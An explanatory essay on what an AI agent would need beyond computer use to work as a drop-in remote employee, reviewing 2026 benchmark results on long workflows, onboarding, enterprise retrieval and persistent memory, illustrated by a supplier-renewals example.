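# What a drop-in remote worker needs beyond operating a computer

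## What a drop-in remote worker is, and what operating a computer covers

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that could fill a remote job the way a new hire does. It would join the company, learn how things work there, use the same software and chat channels as its colleagues, and be responsible for an area of work over weeks and months. "Drop-in" means that the employer would not have to redesign the work around it. The idea appears in forecasts of AI's economic effects because such a system could in principle take over any job that a person can do from home with a laptop.

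Such a system would be an agent, which is a language model run in a loop. The model reads a description of the situation and proposes an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. Software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the work is complete. A chatbot, by contrast, produces a reply and stops. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the move from chatbots to agents as a change in what people want from these systems, from better answers to completed work.

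At each step, the model draws on information from its weights and its context window. The weights are numbers that are set by training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. They hold what it learned in training, such as English, accounting conventions and the usual layout of a spreadsheet program, but almost nothing about the internal affairs of a particular employer. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time, and everything specific to today's work has to fit in it. Anything an agent learned about an employer on Monday is gone on Tuesday unless software saved it and put it back in the context window.

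That software is part of the harness, the program around the model that gives it context, carries out its actions and stores its notes. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts the model and the harness together as the agent. The workspace is outside the agent and consists of the files, applications, messages and people it deals with.

### Aschenbrenner's account

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave an early and influential description of the drop-in remote worker in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024) attributed AI progress to more computing power, better algorithms and "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps that keep a model from applying abilities it already has. In one of his examples, GPT-4 could solve only about 2% of the problems on a benchmark of real software repairs, but it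 solved between 14% and 23% inside the harness of Devin, an early coding agent.

He listed five handicaps of the models of the day:

- They had no long-term memory.
- They could not use a computer, apart from a few narrow tools.
- They mostly answered without thinking first.
- They could hold a short exchange, but could not go away for a day or a week, research a problem, consult people and come back with a report.
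- They lacked the relevant background on the user's company and work.

He drew three ingredients of a future coworker from this list. He called the first the onboarding problem. He thought GPT-4 had the raw ability to do a decent part of many people's jobs, but that it resembled a clever new hire five minutes after arrival, who has not read the company's documents or chat history or talked to anyone on the team. Such a person is of little use on the first morning but becomes useful within a month. He suggested giving the model a very long context window, into which an employer could load all this material. He had some grounds for optimism, since context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that model had learned to translate a rare language from a dictionary and a grammar placed in its context.

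The next ingredient was reasoning over long stretches. Models in 2024 could think coherently for the equivalent of a few minutes of human work. Aschenbrenner thought a modest amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward) might teach them to plan, notice mistakes and keep going for far longer. The last ingredient was computer use, which he called perhaps the most straightforward of the three. It covered joining video calls, writing messages and emails, reading shared documents and using the company's applications.

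Together, the three make a drop-in remote worker. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the chapter of the series that sets out the forecast, he imagined an agent that goes through onboarding like a human hire, messages colleagues on Slack, uses the company's software and spends the equivalent of weeks completing a big project independently. He argued that "drop-in" matters economically because weaker systems require a company to change its workflows and build infrastructure before they become useful, which takes a long time. A system that fits an existing position needs much less of this, so he expected that the economic effect might arrive rather suddenly. He thought all this plausible by the end of 2027, though he added that the error bars were large and that progress might leave the world with "expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers".

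Aschenbrenner's description leaves parts of a job implicit. Somebody else assigns the agent its project, so he does not address how it would choose one. The agent messages colleagues and at one point consults them, but he does not discuss how it would know that a decision belongs to someone else, or what it should do while it waits for a reply. He touches on learning from correction in a different part of the essay, on training data, where he notes that there is no good way to move what a model learns in its context back into its weights. These gaps may not be oversights. He can be read as assuming that a model clever enough to carry out a month-long project would also know when to ask, though whether it would is an empirical question.

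In August 2024, Kannegieter objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that giving a model access to the internet and other tools would not make it better at judging which tool to use, when to use it or which information to trust. A similar doubt applies to long context, because a model that can fit a company's whole chat history in its context window must still pick out the one message relevant to today's decision.

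Later results have weakened parts of Kannegieter's case. He argued that language models cannot reason, and cited a set of abstract puzzles called ARC on which the best model then scored 43%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports a score of 98.5% on the first version of ARC. But his narrower point about discernment does not depend on his claim about reasoning, and recent tests of computer use give it some support.

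### Operating an interface, completing a task, holding a job

People often fail to distinguish three things that an office worker does. The first is operating an interface, which means getting the software to do what one intends, such as finding the right menu, filling in the date field or attaching the file. Success is usually visible within seconds. "Computer use" here means only operating an interface, whether the agent works through the screen, keyboard and mouse or through equivalent programmatic tools.

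Completing a specified task takes more than performing individual interface operations. The agent must bring about a result that someone has specified, perhaps through hundreds of those operations. In Xu and colleagues' scheme, a task has an objective, constraints, resources, permissions and conditions for valid completion. Those conditions can be very concrete. In a test called AndroidWorld, an agent asked to send a text message gets credit only if the intended message is in the phone's message database.

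Holding a job differs from both in when the responsibility ends, a dimension Xu and colleagues call work persistence. At one extreme, responsibility ends when the agent delivers its result. At the other, it continues across stages and events, because other people have to approve or contribute, or because something happens later that makes an earlier result wrong. No single deliverable completes an assignment of this kind, so it has to name conditions to maintain and how long to maintain them. Xu and colleagues add a second dimension, work openness, which is how much of the relevant information and rules the agent must discover for itself.

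Most office jobs rank fairly high on both dimensions. An employee responsible for an area is given some tasks already defined, but has to notice and define many others. Success at specified tasks is therefore weaker evidence that a worker can do a job than it looks, because whoever wrote the specification has already done some of the employee's work.

### How good computer use is in late 2026

Agents now operate software well on short tasks. The original OSWorld benchmark, from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, tests agents on a real desktop with tasks that take a person a median of about two minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results for the current version, listed a top score of 90.2% in August 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without any extra coding channel.

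*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, contains 108 longer workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial document and using an old reimbursement portal. It has to pick the correct amount from a receipt that shows several, match the order against email and bank records, and find an employee number that appears only in an earlier claim. Midway through, an email arrives that changes the facts. Nothing on the computer resolves one inconsistency in the records, so the agent has to ask a simulated user, a language model that plays the person who assigned the work.

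Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and there are two ways to score the results. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI benchmarks, defines binary accuracy as the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints that an agent satisfies. The best configuration in the June 2026 paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum thinking, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8%. The fully completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to the partial score, and the other 34.2 points come from the remaining 79.4% of tasks. The agent therefore earned about 43% of the credit on average for the tasks it failed, which is of little use to an accounts department that needs a correct claim form.

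In September OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, so the closest figure in the paper is 54.8%, not 20.6%. The two are still only loosely comparable, because OpenAI used a revised August version of the benchmark and ran only the tasks that work without internet access. It is fairer to compare GPT-6 Astra with the other models in OpenAI's table, which were tested under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%.

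Newer results show progress on full completion. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the *OSWorld 2.0* benchmark, keeps a leaderboard that listed Claude Opus 5 first in late November 2026, with 44.33% of tasks complete. A second entry for the same model, with the same effort setting and way of calling tools, has 31.43%. The leaderboard includes no explanation for the gap. Steel, a vendor that maintains its own tracker of these scores, warns that the benchmark's June and August versions differ in tasks and grading, and that the main risk for readers is mixing scores from the two.

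| Model and who ran it | Tasks completed in full | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Yuan and colleagues | 20.6% | 54.8% | Original paper, June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | not given | 72.6% | August version, offline subset |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | August version, with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5, Snorkel AI leaderboard | 44.33% | 77.67% | Maximum effort, first entry |
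| Claude Opus 5, Snorkel AI leaderboard | 31.43% | 68.31% | Maximum effort, second entry |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta), Snorkel AI leaderboard | 39.25% | 69.56% | Maximum effort |

The harness also affects what a score measures. Most of the official baselines control the computer only through its graphical interface. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a system for running agents on long tasks, adds shell commands, which let the agent inspect files and run scripts directly. It also uses one model, Qwen3.7-Plus, as the agent, the simulated user and the evaluator. Its scores therefore measure a different combination of things from those baseline scores, even though the tasks have the same names.

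Given these reservations, the best agents of late 2026 probably finish between three and nearly five in ten of these tasks without a flaw. Speed is probably not what limits them, since Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation of working times.

Yuan and colleagues found that the agents of mid-2026 rarely had trouble with basic control of the interface. Instead, they violated constraints stated in the instructions, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they could have asked the simulated user, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. Kannegieter's point about discernment roughly holds here, since the agents had the tools, including a way to ask questions, but used them poorly.

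Some failures still come from operating the interface. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a write-up of a talk Mengqi Yuan gave in September, lists perception among four recurring kinds of failure. Agents had difficulty with video tutorials and unfamiliar applications. They also take a screenshot, think and then act, so a moving pop-up may have moved by the time they click. Computer use is not fully solved, but missing updates, failing to ask questions and forgetting details account for a large share of the failures on tasks that last an hour or two, and in a job these errors can accumulate over weeks.

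### An example: three weeks of supplier renewals

Suppose a company that makes laboratory equipment hires a remote operations analyst to handle supplier renewals. About sixty contracts come up for renewal over the year, for software, packaging, freight and machine maintenance. For each one, the analyst has to check the terms, get a price, obtain approval, and either renew or give notice before the deadline. On the first day, the manager gives a one-sentence instruction: "Keep the renewals under control and don't let us overpay."

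In the first week, the analyst receives accounts for the contract database, the purchasing system, email and chat, along with a written purchasing policy. The manager sends back the analyst's first renewal summary because it leaves out last year's price. On Thursday, in a chat thread mostly about something else, the finance director mentions that every renewal above $20,000 now needs two competing quotes, but nobody updates the policy document.

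In the second week, the head of procurement, who approves the larger renewals, goes on leave until the end of the month. Her automatic reply does not name a deputy.

In the third week, the packaging and freight-software contracts both need a decision by Friday, and there is time to negotiate only one of them properly. The maintenance contract renews automatically unless the company gives notice 60 days before the term ends. A later amendment extended the service period without making clear whether it also extended the term, so the notice deadline is either next Tuesday or months away.

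Every one of these episodes involves some clicking, and an agent of late 2026 could do most of it.

| Episode | Operating the software | The rest of the work | Part of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| First days | Open the database, download the contracts | Find out who decides what and which suppliers the company depends on | Onboarding |
| New rule about quotes | Read the thread, request quotes in the purchasing system | Apply the rule two weeks later, in a different conversation | Persistent memory |
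| Summary sent back | Add last year's price | Include it in every later summary without a reminder | Learning on the job |
| All three weeks | Update the tracking sheet | Keep the sheet, the quotes and the promises to suppliers consistent as facts change | Coherence over a long project |
| Approver on leave | Send the request, open the automatic reply | Find another route to approval and get on with other work meanwhile | Asynchronous communication |
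| Ambiguous contract | Open the contract and its amendment | Decide whether to settle the reading alone or take it to a lawyer, and how soon | Judgment about when to ask |
| Colliding deadlines | Enter the two decisions | Decide which negotiation gets the time | Choosing what to work on |

A benchmark designer could turn much of this into a specified task, such as "Renew the packaging contract by Friday, attach two quotes, and send it to the operations director for approval." The agents in the table of scores would have a fair chance of completing that task. But in the actual job, the analyst has to work out the instruction, which means remembering a chat message from two weeks earlier, finding out who can approve a contract while the head of procurement is away, and deciding that packaging comes before freight.

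## Onboarding: learning how one employer works

Onboarding means learning what a job requires a worker to know about one employer's people, systems, rules and goals. Psychologists who study newcomers at work define it more broadly. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 256 studies, treats it as the process that turns an organization's outsiders into insiders. It lists acceptance by colleagues among the results, along with mastery of the tasks and a clear understanding of one's role. Agents need the knowledge first, though acceptance may come to matter for them too.

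Getting that knowledge takes four things, and the analyst who handles supplier renewals needs all of them:

- Permission to reach the information, such as an account in the contract database and membership of the right chat channels.
- Finding it. The finance director's remark about competing quotes is in a thread about something else.
- Knowing which version is in force. The written purchasing policy still contains the old rule.
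- Knowing whom to ask about things nobody has written down, such as who approves contracts while the head of procurement is away.

Doing well at some parts of onboarding does not make up for failing at another. An analyst who has every password and can find the purchasing policy in seconds will still follow an outdated rule if they don't know it has changed.

### How people learn a new workplace

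Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (*A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*, 2021) interviewed 32 Microsoft developers who had recently joined a team and 15 managers who had recently gained a new developer. The newcomers had to learn the code, the customers, the tools and procedures, and who was responsible for what in their own team and neighboring ones. They learned much of this by working, and 41 of the 61 tasks discussed in the interviews taught the developer something. Newcomers usually tried the documentation first and then asked people, and a mentor helped partly by knowing which colleague to send them to. Ten of the managers considered newcomers fully onboarded once they could work independently, for example by answering customers' questions or leading a complicated feature. Earlier research cited in the paper found that this could take more than six months, even for people who moved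 within the same company.

Remote hires are a closer comparison for a drop-in remote worker. In *Please Turn Your Cameras On*, Rodeghero, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) surveyed 267 developers who joined Microsoft in the first half of 2020, when the pandemic had sent everyone home. Some waited for equipment or could not get software from home. One spent close to two weeks setting up a development environment because nobody had documented the common problems. Others found documentation out of date or scattered over too many places to search. Some asked for less help than they would have in an office because they did not like to interrupt a stranger by chat with a half-formed question. Most of those who answered thought their difficulties had to do with the pandemic, but complaints about bad documentation predate it.

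Rodeghero and colleagues recommend giving each new hire a mentor and a trivial first task, such as correcting a spelling mistake. Even a task this small takes the newcomer through the whole routine of building the software, submitting a change and having a colleague review it.

People also learn by watching. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens if 'Absorbing by Observation' Disappears?* describes a London lawyer who kept three trainees at desks in his office so they could hear his difficult phone calls and watch him redraft documents. Remote hires lose most of this, although offices may never have provided it very reliably. In LeadDev's *Your junior engineers don't need an office. They need you* (2026), the consultant Alison Geskin argues that learning this way mainly helped juniors who happened to sit near the right person.

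An agent could in principle observe far more than a trainee in a corner, since it could read every chat channel and call transcript it has access to, but it would miss anything people do elsewhere. One of the Microsoft hires complained that their team talked in private messages, which left no shared channel to learn from. An agent on that team would have had the same problem. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing knowledge inside organizations, adds that much of what employees know stays with them because they do not know who could use it and nothing prompts them to pass it on. Some hide it deliberately. So a newcomer has to ask. In a 2023 meta-analysis that Bauer and colleagues summarize, newcomers who sought more information and feedback tended to understand their tasks and role better, though this correlation does not show that asking was the cause.

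### The context a senior engineer holds

In January 2026 the software engineer Edward Yang (ezyang) explained why agents need to know a project's context in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*. Suppose someone asks a coding agent for a simple calculator program, and it also builds an automated test suite, a crash reporter and a system for collecting usage data. This would be absurd for a private script, but if the person plans to release the program to users, leaving out the tests would be negligent. The request is the same in both cases, and a senior engineer knows enough about the project to tell which case applies.

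A senior engineer who joins a large company to lead a multi-year project starts by reviewing existing code, reading documents, talking to people, shadowing the engineers who respond to outages and doing a few small starter tasks. Yang considers three ways an agent might acquire the same context. The employer could write it all into the prompt, but would have to do so again for every project. It could instead give the agent general instructions for gathering context, which would carry over to other projects, but Yang suspects these would be less useful, and the agent would still have to get some of the information from people. Or developers could solve continual learning, so that an agent builds up context by doing the job. That would often be slow, because the agent would have to take a feature all the way to production to get experience of doing so.

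Yang concludes that agents' time horizons may not keep growing on trend. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The research organization METR publishes the best-known estimates.) He expects a sharp change once a task requires more context than the harness can supply during the work. He gives no date or number for this forecast, and a test that gives the agent all the context it needs cannot check it. Yang also mentions an obstacle unrelated to ability. People expect an assistant to start on the request, and would be surprised if a coding agent began by asking about partner teams and the organization's priorities for the half-year.

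### Loading, searching and written instructions

Aschenbrenner's idea of loading everything into a very long context window can work for a small team, but a company's records soon outgrow the window. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built an artificial archive of about 500,000 documents for a fictional technology company, including 275,000 from Slack and 120,000 from email. If the documents averaged only 200 tokens each, the archive would be 100 times the size of a million-token window. Even if everything fit, the worker would still have to determine which of two contradictory documents applies.

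The usual alternative is to search the company's systems when a question comes up and put only the results in the context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Sun and colleagues compared three search methods on 500 questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write the answers. GPT-5.4 answered 68.8% of the questions correctly with keyword search, 60.6% with an agent that explored the folders using command-line tools, and 51.4% with vector search, which matches texts by similarity of meaning.

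Keyword search did well when a question used the same words as the document (79.4%) and badly when it did not (44.8%). This is a problem for a newcomer, who has not yet learned the company's project names and acronyms. Vector search, which should handle such questions better, did even worse on them, perhaps because its models are trained on public text that contains little internal jargon. As the archive grew from 5,000 documents to its full size, both keyword and vector search found a smaller share of the relevant documents.

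All three systems recognized every question that the archive could not answer, and keyword search handled 90% of the questions about contradictory documents. But there were only 20 questions of each kind, and contradictions can be subtler than the ones tested. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test built on 30 simulated projects, includes questions about what a report contained before a particular change, for which the latest version is the wrong one to use. The renewals analyst also needs to find the right earlier version when a supplier disputes an invoice under last year's terms.

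Staff can also write down what a newcomer should know. In software projects they usually put it in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads into the context window. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Mistral Vibe puts the project's main instruction file in the prompt and adds instruction files from subfolders only when the agent reads something there. This saves space, but the agent won't see a rule kept in a subfolder it never opens.

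More than 60,000 public projects have such a file, but the evidence that these files help is weak. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects with no file, a model-generated file, and the file written by the project's developers. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated ones lowered it by 2%, but either difference could easily be due to chance. Costs rose by over 20% on average. The agents followed the files' instructions, using a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. However, the code overviews in many files did not help them find the relevant code sooner. A later experiment on three Python projects, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also detected no gain in correctness, though it could not rule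 out a gain smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points.

These results may understate what instruction files could do inside a company. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each task as a precise specification, and designed new tests to pass any solution that met it, so an unwritten house rule could hardly affect the score. They advise using the files only for specific requirements that the project does not already document. Somebody then has to notice those requirements, which experienced staff may find hard because they no longer think about them.

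### Exploring and asking: Trainee-Bench

When the information an agent needs is neither in the prompt nor easy to find by searching, the agent has to explore or ask a colleague. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei et al., 2026) tests this with Trainee-Bench, in which the agent is a new intern at a simulated company. The benchmark has 181 task templates, such as auditing transactions, attending a meeting, monitoring a website or planning an advertising campaign. A program fills in the names, files and figures at random, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing answers. The templates are used in 50 scenarios with two to six tasks each. Tasks have deadlines, and some come up only during a meeting the agent has to attend.

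Each task's prompt gives the goal but not the clues needed to achieve it. The agent has to find these in files or get them from colleagues played by language models. For example, a simulated marketing manager will say where the advertising handbook is if the agent asks how to plan a campaign, but has instructions not to volunteer anything else. In the website task, the agent should ask human resources who maintains the site, discuss the problem with that person, and get an authorization code from a manager, but in one run it did none of these things.

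The table shows the share of tasks each model completed and its checkpoint score, a partial score like the one in *OSWorld 2.0*. Fu and colleagues revised the paper after its first version in January 2026. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, ranks first in the revised results, which do not break down the last three models' scores by difficulty.

| Model | Tasks completed | Checkpoint score | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed |
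|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 0.63 | 46% | 32% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23% | 0.59 | 37% | 8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 0.49 | 37% | 8% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 0.54 | 34% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 14% | 0.37 | 24% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.38 | 26% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4% | 0.13 | 6% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 45% | 0.72 | not given | not given |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 27% | 0.65 | not given | not given |
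| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 0.32 | not given | not given |

Every model with a breakdown by difficulty except Gemini 3 Flash lost more than three quarters of its success rate on the hard tasks. These tasks hide more of the information, but they also take more steps, and some require mathematical optimization, so the drop does not measure onboarding alone. In another breakdown, which isolates onboarding somewhat better, all six models scored lower on tasks that required them to discover clues than on tasks that required them to extract information from data. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, scored 0.63 on discovering clues and 0.79 on extracting information. Some models also did worse when they had more tasks at once. Gemini's success rate was 50% in scenarios with two tasks and 36% in those with six, while Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 showed no clear pattern.

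Fu and colleagues attribute Gemini's strong result to thoroughness, since it made 232 tool calls per scenario while most of the others made around 100 or fewer. But GLM-5 did better with 79, which suggests that knowing where to look can make many of those calls unnecessary.

Two further experiments look at what happens after the first day. In one, an agent received feedback on every requirement it missed on the first day and wrote notes for itself. On a second simulated day, it did the same types of task with new details. GPT-4o's checkpoint score still fell from 0.42 to 0.36, and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33. Both got worse on easy tasks and slightly better on hard ones. The paper's explanation is that the notes were about particular mistakes, and the agent often made different ones on the second day. This is thin evidence about how agents learn from feedback, because the models were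 already old in 2026 and Fu and colleagues report no margin of error for these small differences.

In the other experiment, a person gave GPT-4o hints, and its average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83. (The paper does not explain why the final scores it lists for the individual tasks average 0.86 instead.) This is limited evidence for the value of a good mentor, because the experiment covered only two tasks, both hard, and the hints contained more than company knowledge. In the advertising task, the score rose from 0.31 to 0.62 when the person supplied correct population data to replace figures the agent had misread from images. It reached 1.00 only when the person also explained that the task was a knapsack problem, a standard type of optimization problem that an employer should not have to teach. The event-planning task is a better example of onboarding. The agent's score rose from 0.17 to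 0.72 when it received the valid dates and the necessary files, but further hints made no difference because it kept getting the calculations wrong.

### Is an agent that has read the archive onboarded?

An agent can read in minutes what would take a new hire months. If onboarding is mostly reading, as Aschenbrenner's proposal implies, current agents should nearly be able to do it. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of this, using models from September 2026. They work for Eon, which developed the benchmark. It generates a fictional company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets, 3,506 recorded sales calls and thousands of other records. Agents can read all of these but cannot write to anyone, so the test measures what they can learn from the records alone.

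When a question or a company document stated every rule the answer required, four of the strongest models answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly with the ability to run code. Gruenbaum and colleagues then added eight questions that depend on a fact that no question or document states but other records imply. In one, the contract record lists a service credit of zero for a customer, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised a discount of five points for every month in which the customer had to report an urgent problem, up to fifteen points. The agent has to find that promise and apply it to the support tickets.

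Each agent tried each question three times. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in a harness that could not run code, was right in 18 of 24 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra was right in 13 in the same harness. The other models were much further behind than on the first set of questions. Claude Sonnet 5 had got 25 of the 27 explicit questions right, but was right in only 6 of 24 attempts on this set. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 22 of 27 to 2 of 24 in the harness that could run code.

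Some of these results support the optimistic view. In its better harness, Claude Fable 5.1 found and applied the spoken remark in all twelve attempts at questions of that type. Both leading models also succeeded in every attempt at working out the company's rules for calculating expected sales, using an old report that lists the results without the rules. A human newcomer would probably need to ask someone for those rules.

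Almost every agent failed when it had to choose between similar records. The company has an abandoned engineering roadmap and a current one, and no agent in 36 attempts correctly identified who had the most open work on the current one. Another question was which of several renewal offers a customer had signed. Only one offer was still valid on the day of signing, and the agents found it once in 36 attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on a similar question where a field in one record names the authoritative system, so the difficulty seems to arise when only dates and other indirect signs show which record counts.

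The four agents built on the two leading models made fewer tool calls on these two questions than on any others, and they never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest that an agent reads the record the question seems to point to, finds a plausible value and stops. It is not clear that being able to read more records would change that. Running code, which lets an agent go through thousands of records at once, tripled GPT-6 Astra's score on the explicit questions but did not improve its score on the hidden ones.

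These findings all come from one artificial company and eight questions, and nobody has measured how well a person would do with the same access. A new employee might also pick the wrong roadmap, but would probably hear about the right one in the first few weeks. Gruenbaum and colleagues describe the missing knowledge as a handful of facts, such as which roadmap to use, and propose giving agents a written list of them, though they have not yet tested whether this works. The list would be closer to the short, specific instruction files that Gloaguen and colleagues recommend than to the overviews that proved useless, and somebody would have to keep it up to date.

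An agent that has read the archive is further along than a new hire on the first morning, and in some respects further than one after a month, but it is not onboarded. The archive leaves out whatever people settled in private or never put into words, and an agent may not notice the gap. *PRAXIS* (2026), which studies unwritten knowledge in software projects, describes a coding agent that did not know about a convention that two components relied on, because it appeared nowhere in the code the agent could read. The agent confidently submitted a tidy solution that failed every test. A new hire could at least suspect that a colleague knew something useful, but the agent had no sign that it needed to ask.

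## Persistent memory across weeks and conversations

After learning that contracts above $20,000 now need two competing quotes, the renewals analyst has to apply that rule to a purchase two weeks later, in a different conversation. To do this, an agent needs persistent memory, which is information stored outside the context window that the agent can use in later sessions. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count unfinished tasks, permissions and commitments to other people as part of this memory, along with facts about the employer.

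A long context window does not provide persistent memory by itself, because the harness still has to save the text and supply it again in the next session. Several years of one person's messages to an assistant might come to half a million tokens, which fits in the largest windows, but rereading them all before every small task would be slow and expensive.

Persistent memory also differs from learning on the job, in which experience makes an agent better at later tasks. An agent can store a note that the manager wants last year's price in every summary without getting better at writing summaries.

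### One rule through the memory cycle

Memory works as a cycle of six steps. Suppose the packaging contract costs $34,000 a year. The finance director's rule then has to go through the following:

1. **Writing.** On Thursday of the first week, the agent has to recognize the remark as worth keeping, although nobody asks it to remember anything.
2. **Storing.** The entry needs the threshold, the date, the speaker and a link to the thread. "Get two quotes" alone would cause needless work on small contracts.
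3. **Noticing.** In the third week, the agent starts on the packaging renewal. Nothing in the task mentions quotes, so something has to prompt a check for relevant rules.
4. **Retrieving.** The search has to return this entry along with the contract's price, since the agent can't apply the threshold without it.
5. **Resolving conflicts.** The agent has to work out that the finance director's remark overrides the older rule in the written policy. The date alone doesn't settle this, because a remark by a junior colleague would not have changed the policy.
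6. **Deleting.** If the director drops the rule next year, the agent has to remove the entry or mark it as expired, and do the same to every checklist or summary that repeats it.

A renewal with only one quote can result from a failure at any of the first five steps, so *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests several steps separately. Its benchmark has 61,210 questions about 3,065 artificial histories, each a series of conversations between a user and an agent. The conversations are about everyday life, not office work. Human reviewers checked which entries an agent should have written, changed and deleted after each conversation. These entries include facts about the user and notes on how this agent should work with this user.

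The 20 models answered 79% to 96% of the questions correctly when they received the right entries. When they had to build, update and search their own memory, the average fell to 48% for models with publicly available weights and 57% for proprietary ones. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did best with 75%.

The models wrote down too little. More than half of what they wrote was right, but models with public weights captured only 15% of the entries they should have, and proprietary models 18%. They were best at capturing explicit rules about the agent's own role and methods, worse at facts and worst at events. The finance director's remark is a fact mentioned in passing, the kind of entry they often missed. Still, many of the missing entries weren't needed to answer any question, since Kimi K3 got its 75% after capturing less than a fifth of the entries it should have.

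Retrieval was better but incomplete. With a correct memory to search, the leading models ranked a relevant entry first for 85% to 89% of the questions, but found less than 63% of all the entries needed. Deletion was the least reliable step. Even with a correct memory and correct new entries, about four in five deletions that models proposed were wrong. Such an agent might erase the rule about quotes because somebody cancelled a single quote.

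The final score also depends on how often a model declines to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at writing entries, but it got only 42% of the questions right with its own memory because it declined to answer another 42%.

### Four designs and what each loses

Most memory systems use one of four designs or combine several of them.

| Design | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain notes files | Text that the agent writes and people can read and correct | Anything the agent did not think worth a line |
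| Search over past text | Every message, action and result in full | Nothing in storage, but a search with the wrong words finds nothing, and replaced rules look like current ones |
| Structured store | Separate facts, often with dates and links between them | Exact wording, and whatever the extraction step overlooks |
| Compressed summary | The gist of a long history in little space | Details such as dates, thresholds and contract numbers |

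Notes files are the simplest form of persistent memory. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) tests one version in which a separate agent goes through past sessions one at a time and decides after each whether to update a single project file.

*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) proposes a design that never discards the original text. The harness adds every message, tool call and result to a plain log, and the agent searches the log with grep, a standard tool for finding strings of text. The agent can then work from short summaries and go back to the log when it needs a detail. It could find the rule about quotes this way, provided it searches for "quotes" or "$20,000".

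A structured store can help when a question depends on how records relate to each other, such as which contracts need the finance director's approval. *Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents* (2026) compared a graph of linked project records with a keyword search over the same content as plain text. On a private project, the graph scored 0.94 out of 1 for how closely the returned records matched the correct set, and the text search scored 0.25. For simpler lookups, the graph had no clear advantage over Mem0, a commercial memory system that extracts facts and finds them by vector search.

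Extraction can also lose the exact words. One of the systems in *MEME* (2026) is instructed not to quote the original text, and it could almost never reproduce exact wording when a question required it. This would be a serious problem for the analyst's maintenance contract, where the notice deadline depends on how the amendment is phrased.

Summaries lose the most information. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) planted facts in the history of coding agents whose harness repeatedly compressed that history into summaries. After the first compression, the summaries contained none of the planted facts. When the harness instead kept the facts in a separate store and inserted them at the right moment, all ten still reached the agent after 138 compressions. The experiment was small, but it is a good reason to keep the original text even when the agent mostly works from a summary. *Engineering Reliable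 Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with an ordinary database and text search, and adding vector search or a graph only if the simpler methods keep failing in a way that these would fix.

### Recalling a fact and acting on it unprompted

If the manager asks, "What is our rule on competing quotes?", the question contains the words needed to search for the rule. "Please renew the packaging contract" doesn't contain those words, even if the rule applies. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent about a tree-nut allergy. The agent answers correctly when later asked about allergies, but when asked for a macaron recipe, it suggests one made with almond flour.

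This happens because the harness first compares the request with the stored entries and passes only the closest matches to the model. The model can identify almonds as an ingredient in macarons, but it can't connect them to the allergy because the search has already left that entry out.

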